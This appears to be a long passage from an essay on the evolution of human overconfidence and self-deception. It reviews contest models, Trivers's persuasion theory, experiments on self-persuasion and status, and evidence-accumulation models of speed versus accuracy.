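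In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later adjustment, with a coefficient of 0.14, after the researchers controlled for initial adjustment. This makes it less likely that people flatter themselves only because they are happy, but some third factor could still produce both. For example, the same genes might make people both cheerful and self-flattering without either trait causing the other. *Self-enhancement and physical health* (Sedikides, 2022) cites evidence that the link between self-enhancement and psychological health is partly heritable.

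People who overrate themselves may benefit from the exaggeration itself, or only from thinking well of themselves. Suppose that two women both rate their reasoning at 7 out of 10, but one scores 7 on tests and the other scores 4. If they are equally happy, a good opinion of oneself may be useful, but exaggerating adds nothing. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, compared six hypotheses about self-perception and adjustment in five studies with 2,823 participants, whose reasoning and vocabulary they tested. Most measures of adjustment depended mainly on how highly people rated themselves, whatever their ability. The results generally counted against both the idea that accuracy is best and the popular view that people do best to exaggerate slightly.

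This fits McKay and Dennett's view that the content of the belief produces the benefit and its falsity is incidental. But the woman who scored 4 can only think highly of herself by being wrong, so any benefit she gets from doing so requires a false belief.

A careful study by Joyce He and Stéphane Côté, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, found even less. They tested four theories about how ability and realistic self-assessment might improve people's lives, and found little support for any of them. The journal that published their paper had agreed to do so before they collected any data, so they had no reason to look for a striking result.

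Even the studies that do find a benefit measure how well people feel, not how many children they leave.

### A model of contests

Overconfidence might also help in competition. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who can each claim a prize, such as a carcass. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

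Individuals in this model claim the prize only if they think they are stronger. If they could judge strength perfectly, the weaker would always give way and nobody would fight. But each one misjudges her rival's strength by a fixed amount, as often too high as too low. An overconfident individual also overestimates her own strength by a fixed amount.

Suppose Ann's strength is 50, her rival's is 48, and everyone misjudges rivals by 5 in either direction. Ann sees her rival as either 53 or 43. If she knows her own strength, she gives way half the time to someone she would have beaten. If she thinks she is 55, she always claims the prize. But she will also claim it half the time against a rival of 58, when she sees him as 53. Overrating herself by 5 is just enough to ensure that she never leaves a prize to a weaker rival, and overrating herself by more would only add fights that she is bound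 to lose.

Which bias evolves depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the cost of a fight.

| Value of the prize | What evolves |
|---|---|
| More than 1.5 times the cost of a fight | Everyone overconfident |
| Between one-third and 1.5 times the cost | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or everyone accurate if misjudgments are small |
| Less than one-third of the cost | Everyone underconfident, or a mixture of accurate and very underconfident individuals if misjudgments are moderate |

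In a more realistic version of the model, misjudgments follow a bell curve. Overconfidence then evolves when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight, and underconfidence evolves when it is worth less. Accuracy survives only exactly at that threshold, which falls to about 0.45 if the winner's cost is a fifth of the loser's. The harder it is to judge rivals, the larger the bias becomes in either direction.

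Overconfidence is useful only up to a point. In the Hawk-Dove game, a simpler contest from biology, hawks always fight and doves always retreat. Johnson and Fowler describe a hawk as infinitely overconfident and a dove as infinitely underconfident. A moderately overconfident individual does better than either because she avoids rivals who are far stronger and doesn't give way to weaker ones.

Overconfidence can spread even though it makes everyone worse off. Johnson and Fowler's formulas give the average payoffs below for a prize of 2 and a fight that lowers each fighter's payoff by 1. The misjudgment is one standard deviation of the difference in strength between two individuals.

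| | Among accurate rivals | Among overconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate individual | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident individual | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The overconfident individual does better in either company, so overconfidence takes over. Once it has, everyone gets 0.52 on average, where a population of accurate individuals would have got 0.66. The difference comes from fighting, since 48% of contests now end in a fight, compared with 17% before. (Johnson and Fowler's supplement says that with this much misjudgment, overconfident individuals can enter an accurate population only if the prize is worth 2.37 fights. The supplement's own payoff formulas put the figure at about 0.9.)

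### Would an accurate person claim too?

Suppose a man's rival claims the prize half the time and the man would win 30% of their fights. The prize is again worth 2, and a fight reduces his payoff by 1. If the rival stays away, the man gets 2. If the rival also claims, the man can expect 0.3 × 2 − 1, or −0.4. Claiming is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.8 on average, and not claiming gets him nothing, so he should claim although he is probably the weaker. Even if he were certain to lose every fight, he would still gain 0.5 on average by claiming, because the rival stays away half the time.

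A man with accurate beliefs who works this out will claim. He misses the 0.8 only if he follows the rule in Johnson and Fowler's model, which is to claim only when he thinks he is stronger. Under that rule, he makes the right choice only if he wrongly believes he is stronger. McKay and Efferson's objection about cautious behaviour also applies to bold behaviour here, so the model needs an explanation for why selection would change his opinion of himself when it could simply have made him bolder.

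The same is true inside the model. Suppose everyone Ann meets is overconfident by 5, and she sees a rival as 53 who is really either 48 or 58. A rival of 48 thinks he is 53 and sees Ann as either 45 or 55, so he claims half the time, and loses when he does. A rival of 58 always claims and always wins. If the two are equally likely and Ann claims, she gets the prize half the time and has to fight three-quarters of the time. She therefore gains on average whenever the prize is worth more than 1.5 fights, which is the same point above which overconfidence takes over. Ann should therefore claim in the same contests whether she knows she is 50 or thinks she is 55.

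Johnson and Fowler accept that their overconfident individuals behave as if they were calculating the odds, but regard overconfidence as a short cut that gives the same result with less thought. Their supplement gives a lower average gain for calculating the odds, because it overlooks the chance that a rival who looks slightly stronger is really weaker. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, compare two ways the brain could produce this behaviour. It could follow a simple rule, to fight only when one feels stronger, while overestimating one's strength, or it could judge strength correctly and be willing to fight opponents who seem slightly stronger. They left it to future studies to decide which describes people better.

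Defenders of the false belief say that it may save time and energy, or may have been easier to evolve. Johnson and colleagues add that natural selection improves traits only in small steps, each of which has to be useful at once. If our ancestors already claimed whatever they felt strong enough to win, a slightly higher opinion of themselves would have helped immediately. Evolving the ability to calculate the odds might have required several changes that were harmful until the last was in place, and selection would have stopped them at the start.

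These are good reasons why selection might favour a simple rule over a calculation, but weaker reasons why it might favour a false belief. The rule "claim unless the rival looks much stronger" is just as simple and quick, and Ann could follow it while knowing her own strength. The defenders need to show that changing people's opinions of themselves was easier than changing how strong a rival had to look before they gave way. That may be true, but nobody knows enough about the ancestral brain to say.

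Some well-designed tests find that people overrate themselves even when accurate answers earn money. Mere boldness in contests would not make people overestimate their scores on a quiz, which suggests that at least part of the bias is in what they believe. But if contests had shaped the bias, people should exaggerate most about the abilities that win contests. Zell and colleagues found instead that the better-than-average effect is weaker for abilities than for personality traits.

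Van Veelen and Nowak suggest another way overconfidence could spread. On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, a winning bet on one number returns 36 times the stake. If 1,000 people each bet their only coin, they lose on average, but about 27 of them end up with 36 coins. If only the 20 richest people had children, all the parents would be gamblers. Overconfidence could therefore spread where a few winners take nearly everything, even if it lowers the average payoff. Here too, a liking for risk would have the same effect as a false belief about one's skill at roulette.

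### Later models

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing to overconfidence, so individuals can exaggerate their strength to rivals as well as to themselves. It assumes that bluffing gives a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm the overconfident individual. In the model, the two evolve together among individuals spread out in space, and both can become common. If they often occur together, some of the success that seems to come from self-deception may come from deceiving others.

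Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, ask why people are both overconfident and loss-averse, meaning that they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Overconfidence encourages action, while loss aversion discourages it. A man who minds losses twice as much as he values gains will bet one coin to win another only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 67%. If he also overrates his chance by 17 percentage points, he will bet when his real chance is above 50%, just as an accurate man who weighed losses and gains equally would.

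In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, de Meza says that "people talk confidently but act cautiously". On this account, overconfidence helps people by impressing others, and caution reduces the damage it does without removing it. In Johnson and Fowler's account, overconfident people must act boldly to benefit, because they gain only by claiming prizes they would otherwise leave. Researchers could compare the two accounts by checking whether people who overrate themselves also compete more, once differences in loss aversion have had their effect.

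### What overconfidence costs

Overconfident people lose money in some settings economists have studied. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had participants decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Those who entered and ranked too low lost money. More people entered when their rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance, and they did worse as a group. This difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

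Overconfidence may also lead investors to trade too much. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined the accounts of more than 35,000 American households in the 1990s. They expected men to be more overconfident about finance than women and therefore to trade more, and men traded 45% more. Trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. But Barber and Odean did not measure confidence, and some men may have traded more because they enjoyed it.

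Confidence also does not always lead people to work harder. In a 2001 study by Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer, students who overrated their academic ability felt better at first, but over their years at college they became less engaged with their studies and their self-esteem fell. They got no better results than students with realistic expectations. A student who thinks he already knows the material has little reason to revise. These findings fit poorly with Bénabou and Tirole's account, in which confidence makes people start work they would otherwise put off. They also seem to conflict with the ten studies in which self-enhancement predicted better adjustment later, although a small average benefit could still leave some groups worse off.

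Overconfidence may also harm people socially. In Dufner and colleagues' analysis, people who exaggerated qualities such as competence and dominance struck others as slightly less warm and trustworthy, with a correlation of −0.10.

Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence may have helped people in the past but become harmful since, because the losses from fighting are now larger relative to the gains. Their model also implies that the bias should be largest where people know least about their rivals, as in wars with unfamiliar enemies or markets for new technology. If they are right, people will be most overconfident where a mistake can do the most damage. To show that overconfidence was ever beneficial, researchers would need estimates of what our ancestors stood to win and lose in contests, which the model does not provide.

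## Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

If overconfidence helps people because it impresses others, as de Meza suggests, they could get the same benefit by lying. A job applicant who knows he is mediocre can say he is excellent, and once hired he can still use his accurate view of himself to decide which tasks to take on. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers gave a reason why an applicant who believed his own praise might do better. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that where animals deceive one another, selection will favour those that spot deceit. That will in turn favour some self-deception, because a deceiver who doesn't know the truth can't give it away.

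### The argument

Trivers's remark grew into a full theory when von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argued that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others without showing the signs of a conscious lie. The argument has five premises:

1. People gain by making others believe false things, such as that they are cleverer or more faithful than they are.
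2. A person who lies knowingly shows it, perhaps by looking nervous, or has to think harder because he must keep both the truth and his story in mind.
3. Listeners notice these signs and believe him less.
4. A person who believes the false thing himself shows no such signs.
5. What he gains when more people believe him is worth more than what he loses by being wrong.

Suppose a man is selling a car with a failing gearbox, and a buyer will pay £1,000 more if she thinks the gearbox is sound. Let L be the chance that she believes him when he is lying, and S the chance that she believes him when he is sincerely mistaken. Let C be what he loses by being wrong about his own car, for instance because he sets out on a long journey in it. He does better to convince himself than to lie when

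(S − L) × £1,000 > C.

If the buyer believes half of all lying sellers and nine in ten sincere ones, sincerity is worth £400 to the seller. If she can't tell them apart, sincerity is worth nothing to him, and he should lie knowingly, since he then knows to stay off the motorway.

If the theory's premises hold, McKay and Efferson's objection that a sensible policy could replace the false belief doesn't apply to it, because someone who knows the odds can decide to be cautious or bold but can't decide to be sincere about something he thinks is false.

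Von Hippel and Trivers claim two further advantages of self-deception, which would help even if the listener missed every sign of lying. Someone who believes his own falsehood avoids the mental effort of managing a lie, and others may punish him less if the truth comes out.

### How well people spot lies

In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which people judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the honest speakers and 53% of the liars. A sincerely mistaken person should look like an honest one. With these figures, sincerity raises the car seller's chance of being believed by 8 percentage points, which is worth about £80 to him.

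DePaulo and several colleagues had already suggested why the judges did so badly. In a 2003 review of how liars behave, they found that much of the behaviour studied had little or no connection with lying.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies make lying too easy, because the liar usually talks to a stranger, has little to lose and faces no questions. A woman who has been married for ten years knows how her husband sounds when he is telling the truth, and she can question him. Their point is fair about familiarity and stakes, but the evidence on questioning is less helpful to the theory. The communication researchers Timothy Levine and Steven McCornack have studied the "probing effect", in which listeners who question a speaker catch no more lies and mostly come to think him more honest.

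Listeners can't have done badly in the laboratory because self-deception evolved faster than their ability to detect it, since the people lying in those studies knew they were lying. A simpler reading is that selection made people calmer liars, which would have let them deceive others while still knowing the truth themselves.

An eight-point advantage could still be enough, since a man who makes some claim about himself every week, and seldom has to act on it, might benefit repeatedly over a lifetime. But the benefit has to outweigh the harm his false belief does him, and the laboratory figures leave a much smaller margin for that than the argument first appears to.

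### Paying people to persuade

Von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged that nobody had tested the theory's key prediction, according to *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, a post about experiments that the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published in 2019. The economists reasoned that if people deceive themselves to persuade others, they should become more confident when they can earn money by persuading someone.

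They had 288 people in Munich spend ten minutes on 15 pattern puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Each person belonged to an anonymous group of four, and the two best in each group earned €2. The experimenters then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they could win €15 later by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then stated in private how likely they thought they were to be in the top two of their group. A payment scheme like the one Mobius and colleagues used gave them a chance of €3 and rewarded honest answers.

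In a follow-up with 400 people, this part of the experiment was the same. An accurate group would have averaged 50%.

| Average stated chance of being in the top two | Expected to persuade someone | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% |

The first result is fragile. A difference of 4.2 points would arise by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.049), and it stops being statistically significant without one participant in the uninformed group, who gave a chance of 5%. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that this participant really wasn't in the top two, and that the theory predicts fewer such realists among people with someone to persuade. The follow-up is a better answer, because the difference was larger and much less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). Combining both experiments gives an estimate of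 about 6 points, with a margin of error from 3 to 9.

People who expected no interview were also overconfident, by about 8 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, so persuasion accounts for only part of the bias. A defender of the theory could say that people form the habit of overconfidence in everyday life, where they often have others to persuade. That may be true but would be hard to check.

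The payments for accuracy were also weak. If the computer is equally likely to draw any probability in the lottery, someone who overstates her chance by 4.2 points loses about a quarter of a cent on average. A contestant who was only rehearsing her claim, and knew it was a little high, had almost no reason to correct it. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele did test whether participants wanted to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy looking forward to a good result or to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for any of these motives.

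Some researchers doubt that this should be called self-deception. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier calls the concept misleading, because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that the mind can hold two versions at once, such as a flattering conscious memory and an accurate unconscious one. The persuasion argument doesn't require two versions, because a contestant who moves from 58% to 62% and believes the higher figure has everything he needs for the interview. An accurate memory would still help him afterwards if he could recall it when it mattered, as Zimmermann's participants seemed to do when they had a reason to remember their bad feedback.

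### Whether sincere confidence convinces anyone

In the second half of the first experiment, the participants who had known nothing about the interviews became employers. Each sat opposite four contestants in turn. The contestant said one sentence giving the probability that he was in the top two, and the employer then had a few seconds to study his face and posture. Employers could win €10 by judging accurately. A contestant won his €15 if a randomly chosen employer had put him among her best two.

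More confident contestants got higher ratings, but that could be because they were better, or had some other quality that employers liked. To isolate the effect of confidence, the computer had drawn a ball for each contestant before the interviews. If he was in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and if he wasn't, 15 were red. On average, one in four of the weaker contestants would get good news they didn't deserve, and one in four of the stronger ones would get undeserved bad news. Among contestants of equal standing, the colour of the ball depended only on chance.

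Good news from the ball raised contestants' private confidence and raised their ratings by 5.7 points. From these two increases, Schwardmann and van der Weele estimated that each extra point of confidence added 0.32 points to the rating, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.57.

Employers seem to have responded to more than the number they heard. After Schwardmann and van der Weele allowed for that number, each point of private confidence still added 0.29 points to employers' ratings. If two contestants both said 80%, but one privately thought 80% and the other 50%, employers would rate the sincere one about 9 points higher. This is the experiment's best evidence that listeners can sense when someone doesn't believe what he is saying. It isn't conclusive, because the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.55, and because good news cheers people up, and a cheerful contestant may make a better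 impression whether or not he feels clever.

In one half of the experiment, expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by 4 to 6 points. In the other half, each point of confidence raised an employer's rating by 0.32 points, so expecting to persuade someone would raise the rating by 1.3 to 2 points. An employer who would have given a contestant a 50% chance would give him 51% or 52%.

Even that gain came at other contestants' expense. Each employer's four ratings had to add up to 200, so if all four contestants had overrated themselves equally, their ratings would have been no higher than if all four had been accurate. Outside the laboratory, employers who know that applicants overrate themselves can discount what they see. If everybody seems 10 points better than he is and employers subtract 10, nobody gains, but an applicant who rated himself accurately would look 10 points worse than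 he is. Soldà, whose experiments come next, cites a 2007 model by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, which implies that once people's beliefs about themselves affect how others treat them, there is no reason to expect evolution to make those beliefs accurate.

Schwardmann and van der Weele had also planned a direct test of the idea that self-deception protects people from those who are good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, employers spent three minutes learning to watch for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that don't fit the words. If the theory is right, sincere confidence should matter more to the trained employers.

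The test failed because of faulty randomisation. About 12 of the 48 contestants in these sessions should have drawn a misleading ball, but very few did, so confidence and ability went together, which made it impossible to separate their effects. Trained employers appeared to ignore confidence and pick the contestants who had done well, but Schwardmann and van der Weele caution against relying on this result, partly because the training was about spotting lies rather than ability. The experiment therefore did not test what it was built to test, whether good lie detectors make self-deception worthwhile, which is the premise on which the theory most depends.

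### Looking only until the answer is right

People can often bring themselves to believe what they want by choosing what to look at. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. They asked some participants to make him likeable, others to make him unlikeable, and the rest to convey their own impression of him. To prepare, everyone watched short videos of Mark and could stop after any of them. For some participants, the videos began with Mark returning a lost wallet and recycling, and ended with him punching a friend. For others, the order was reversed.

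Participants who had to make Mark likeable stopped sooner if the nice videos came first. They then thought better of him, and other people found their essays more convincing. The reverse happened among those who had to make him unlikeable. Von Hippel told Scientific American that people seem to understand intuitively that they persuade better once they have convinced themselves.

Another explanation could simply be that people stop watching to save time. Someone who has to praise Mark and has already seen him return a wallet has something to write about, so he may stop there and end up with a rosy view of Mark because he has seen only the good half of the videos. That view would be a side effect of efficient preparation, though it might still improve his essay.

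Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, studied how people search for information about themselves. They gave 600 people online a general-knowledge quiz. Half then wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores. The other half estimated their scores first. Nobody knew about the second task while doing the first, and both tasks paid for success. Before either task, some participants could pick ten of their thirty answers and find out whether they were right. The researchers later repeated this version with 100 students in a laboratory.

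Participants who were about to write the essay chose to check questions they had mostly got right, while those who were about to estimate their scores chose harder ones. The table compares each group's success on the questions they checked with their success on the whole quiz.

| Success on checked questions, compared with the whole quiz | About to persuade | About to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Online | the same | 12 points lower |
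| Laboratory | 12 points higher | 5 points lower |

Soldà and colleagues describe this as biased search, but online it was the accuracy group that chose an unrepresentative sample of their answers to check. Someone who is sure that Paris is the capital of France learns nothing by checking it, so it made sense for them to look up doubtful answers instead. The would-be persuaders chose a representative sample of their answers online and a flattering one only in the laboratory.

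The effect on belief was similar. Across all the online conditions, people who wrote the essay first thought they had got 23.2 answers right, against 22.5 for the others, although the two groups' real scores were almost identical at 23.8 and 23.9. Both groups underestimated their scores, so wanting to persuade made people more accurate as well as more confident. Both groups overestimated the share of other people they had beaten, those who wrote first by 23 percentage points and the others by 19. In the laboratory, those who wrote first did overestimate their scores, by about 1.3 answers, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

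Soldà and colleagues predicted that the effect would grow as people got more freedom to choose their feedback, but found no clear evidence that it did. They did find that confidence made people more persuasive. Among the 297 people who chose their own feedback, each extra answer a person believed they had right raised readers' estimates of that person's score by 0.63, although this increase was not distinguishable from zero for the online participants alone.

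That figure assumes that the order of the tasks changed the essays only by changing beliefs. Soldà and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, and it is doubtful. Participants who wrote the essay first stated their beliefs afterwards, so writing it may have made them more confident, rather than confidence shaping the essay. The other participants had just tried to count their mistakes before writing, which could have made their essays less persuasive even if it did not change their beliefs.

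### Debaters who talk themselves round

Economists have reported stronger effects in other settings, though mostly on beliefs other than people's opinions of themselves. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, people negotiated over an invented lawsuit. Pairs who knew which side they were on before they read the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who found out afterwards. In a 2017 study, Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche paid some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment. These advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the investment for themselves.

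Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, went to four international debating competitions to see whether this happens outside the laboratory. Organisers of such competitions randomly assign teams to defend or attack a motion, so debaters often have to argue for things they don't believe. They have 15 minutes to prepare and can't do research. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had been debating for more than two years on average.

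The researchers questioned the debaters after they had prepared, just before they spoke. One motion was to regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. Debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely the side defending the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the results. The researchers paid them for accuracy on both estimates.

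Before the teams knew which side they were on, their factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were 7 points apart on the convenient facts and 6 points apart on who would win in the other rooms. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments hardly changed this, as the gap on the facts narrowed to 5 points and the gap on who would win widened to 8. Before the debate, donations to charities on one side of the question barely differed between the two sides.

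Better and more experienced debaters distorted the facts less, but were just as biased about which side would win. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. This is weaker evidence that incentives don't matter than it seems, because being 3.5 points off costs a debater only about 6 cents on average, even with the larger prize.

Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, though close to what Schwardmann and van der Weele had found in Munich. The laboratory average may be too high. Schwardmann and colleagues mention publication bias, and a replication of Babcock's study found effects about half the original size.

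The debaters also show how people can come to believe their own case without having evolved specifically to do so. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias came partly from debaters thinking up more arguments for their own side. Someone who has spent 15 minutes looking for arguments against free movement may have six against and two in favour. A perfect reasoner would remember that he had searched on only one side and give the difference less weight. People who forget to do that will be biased whether or not the bias makes them more persuasive.

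Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores, as Trivers would expect. But people have usually heard more arguments for what they already believe, which could also explain the higher scores.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking people to prepare a case that nobody will hear. The bias should be just as large as with an audience if it is a side effect of one-sided thinking, but smaller if it evolved for persuasion. In the second case, it should also grow when the listeners are numerous or hard to fool. The Munich experiments come closer to separating the explanations than the debates do, because nobody asked the contestants to prepare arguments before they stated their beliefs. But the contestants may have started to think about how to sell themselves as soon as they heard about the €15.

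An older experiment fits the theory less well. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid some of them to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than students who had told no lie, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. If people deceive themselves for gain, one might expect more money to produce more self-deception. But the students were paid for saying the words and didn't need anyone to believe them, so the experiment tests Trivers's idea only loosely. Festinger thought that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while a student who had lied for $1 would feel more comfortable if he decided that the task wasn't so bad.

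### Confidence and status

Confidence might also help people gain status in a group. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), by Cameron Anderson and three colleagues, describes six studies of this idea. Overconfident people gained other people's esteem, both in groups that had just met and in groups that had been together longer. They behaved in ways that made them look competent. When the researchers made people want status more, their confidence rose.

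In another study, von Hippel and his colleagues followed 894 Australian schoolboys for two years to compare three possible benefits of overconfidence. Boys who overrated their athletic ability or intelligence did not have better mental health or better results in sport or school afterwards. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest this may be because teenage boys care more about sport.

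Trivers's theory predicts this pattern, which counts against the idea that confidence helps mainly by making people happier or more motivated. But the pattern is only a correlation. If the measure of athletic ability missed some real skill, such as reading the game in football, a boy with that skill would look overconfident and also be popular because of the skill. The explanation for the intelligence result was also proposed only after the result was known.

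None of the work on status shows that people have to believe their own claims to gain it, since a good actor might rise just as fast. Gary Charness, Aldo Rustichini and Jeroen van de Ven found in 2018 that people overstate their ability when this might scare opponents away from a contest. That looks more like bluffing than self-deception, although some of the people may not have been fully aware that they were overstating.

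### When the truth comes out

Mercier expects overconfidence to backfire in the long run. Two sets of experiments on what happens when people discover the overconfidence had different results. In 2013 Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore let group members learn how good an overconfident colleague really was, and they still saw him in a positive light.

In 2019 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people assess possible advisers and collaborators, some overconfident and some cautious, and then revealed how well each had performed. At first people preferred the overconfident ones. Afterwards, they thought worse of those who had made overconfident claims than of the cautious ones, but still preferred those who had only looked and sounded sure. A confident manner is harder to check against results than a stated number.

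These results suggest that a confident manner is safer than a confident claim, which fits the theory that sincere belief persuades partly through the face and voice. In most of these experiments, though, participants had little to lose by trusting the wrong person, whereas a hunting party that followed an overconfident leader for a week would have had more reason to be angry.

Von Hippel and Trivers also make a separate claim about punishment, that people are more lenient towards a deceiver who believed what he said. To benefit from this, he has to convince them afterwards that he was sincere, and the judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies could hardly tell sincere people from liars. A buyer whose gearbox fails on the way home has little reason to think that the seller had fooled himself too.

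## How speed trades against accuracy

Believing in his gearbox can help the car seller because of how the buyer reacts. Deciding quickly can help even when nobody else is involved and the decider's beliefs don't change the situation, because evidence takes time to collect. In the 1940s Alan Turing and the statistician Abraham Wald independently worked out when to stop collecting it. Wald was studying how many items to inspect from a batch of goods before rejecting it. Psychologists later found that the same method described how people make simple choices.

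### Adding up cues

Suppose a walker reaches a fork at dusk and has no idea which of the two paths leads to the village. Now and then she hears a faint sound from the village, such as a dog barking, but the wood echoes, so each sound seems to come from the correct side only 60% of the time. She counts the sounds that seem to come from each side and takes a path once its count is ahead by a set margin. Psychologists call this evidence accumulation.

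Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the village is on the left by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each sound from the right divides them by 1.5. A sound from one side therefore cancels a sound from the other, and only the difference between the two counts matters. Four sounds to none and seven sounds to three both make the odds about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

If she waits for a lead of k, the chance that she chooses correctly is

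A = 0.6ᵏ / (0.6ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ).

Each sound has a 60% chance of moving the count one step towards the correct path and a 40% chance of moving it one step back, so on average it moves the count 0.2 steps towards the correct path. When she stops, the correct path is ahead by k with probability A and behind by k otherwise, so its average lead is k × (2A − 1). Dividing that lead by 0.2 gives the average number of sounds she needs.

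Suppose the wrong path would waste an hour. The last two columns below show the total time she can expect to lose, both from listening and from choosing wrongly. The first assumes she hears a sound every 0.01 hours (36 seconds), and the second assumes one every 0.05 hours (three minutes).

| Lead she waits for | Accuracy | Average number of sounds | Hours lost, frequent sounds | Hours lost, rare sounds |
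|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 69% | 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 84% | 13 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 92% | 25 | 0.33 | 1.34 |

The more accurate she already is, the more sounds she needs to improve further. Going from a lead of one to a lead of two takes about three more sounds and adds 9 percentage points of accuracy, while going from four to six takes about twelve more and adds 8. When sounds are frequent, she does best to wait for a lead of four and accept being wrong one time in six. When they are rare, she should act on the first one, although she will be wrong 40% of the time. If they come more than six minutes apart, she should not listen at all, because waiting for even the first would do more harm than good.

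Her confidence matches her accuracy throughout. When she acts on the first sound, she is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Stopping early leaves her less certain and more often wrong, but it does not bias her towards either path.

People adjust their margins in roughly this way. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) showed the count on a screen as a pigeon wandering left and right between two piles of seeds. Sixty participants decided when to stop watching and say which pile it was heading for. They had 600 steps to use in each round and earned a coin for every correct answer. When wrong answers cost nothing, quick guesses earned the most. When each wrong answer cost four coins, participants let the pigeon go further before answering, typically by another 8% of the distance from the centre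 to the edge.

In a third round, a wrong answer carried a 30-step penalty, so almost any margin earned about the same, and participants made no consistent change. A separate group of 60 people, who saw clear and unclear trials in random order, were less flexible. They used the same margin for both, although a larger margin on the clear trials would have earned them more.

### What happens when one mistake is worse

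Now suppose the left path crosses a bog, so taking it by mistake wastes two hours, while taking the right path by mistake still wastes one. As with the walker and the snake, she should lean toward the choice where a mistake does less harm, so she should require a smaller margin of evidence to go right than to go left. The table gives the pair of margins that loses her the least time on average.

| Time between sounds | Lead needed to go right | Lead needed to go left | Wrongly goes right | Wrongly goes left |
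|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hours | 4 | 6 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.02 hours | 1 | 5 | 63% | 5% |
| 0.05 hours | none | never goes left | 100% | 0% |

The fourth column is the share of times she goes right when the village is on the left, and the fifth is the share of times she goes left when it is on the right. As time matters more, the less serious mistake becomes far more common and the worse one becomes rarer. When the sounds are three minutes apart, she should go right without listening.

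She can get the same result by starting the count ahead on one side. Margins of four and six are equivalent to starting one step towards the right and requiring a lead of five either way, as *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* also notes. Her choices would be the same, but her beliefs might differ. In the middle row, her count would start two steps towards the right and she would need a lead of three, so one sound from the right would be enough. If she judged her confidence from the count, she would feel 77% sure when the evidence supported only 60%. If she knew that two of the three steps were there because of the bog, her choices would still be biased but her confidence would not.

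Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested how time pressure affects people's bias toward a better-paid answer. They told participants which of two answers would pay more, then showed them something hard to judge. Participants had to answer within a quarter of a second of a signal, which came either early or late. They favoured the better-paid answer most when the signal came early, and less as they had longer to look. Of the three mechanisms the researchers considered, only a starting point shifted toward the better-paid answer fitted this pattern.

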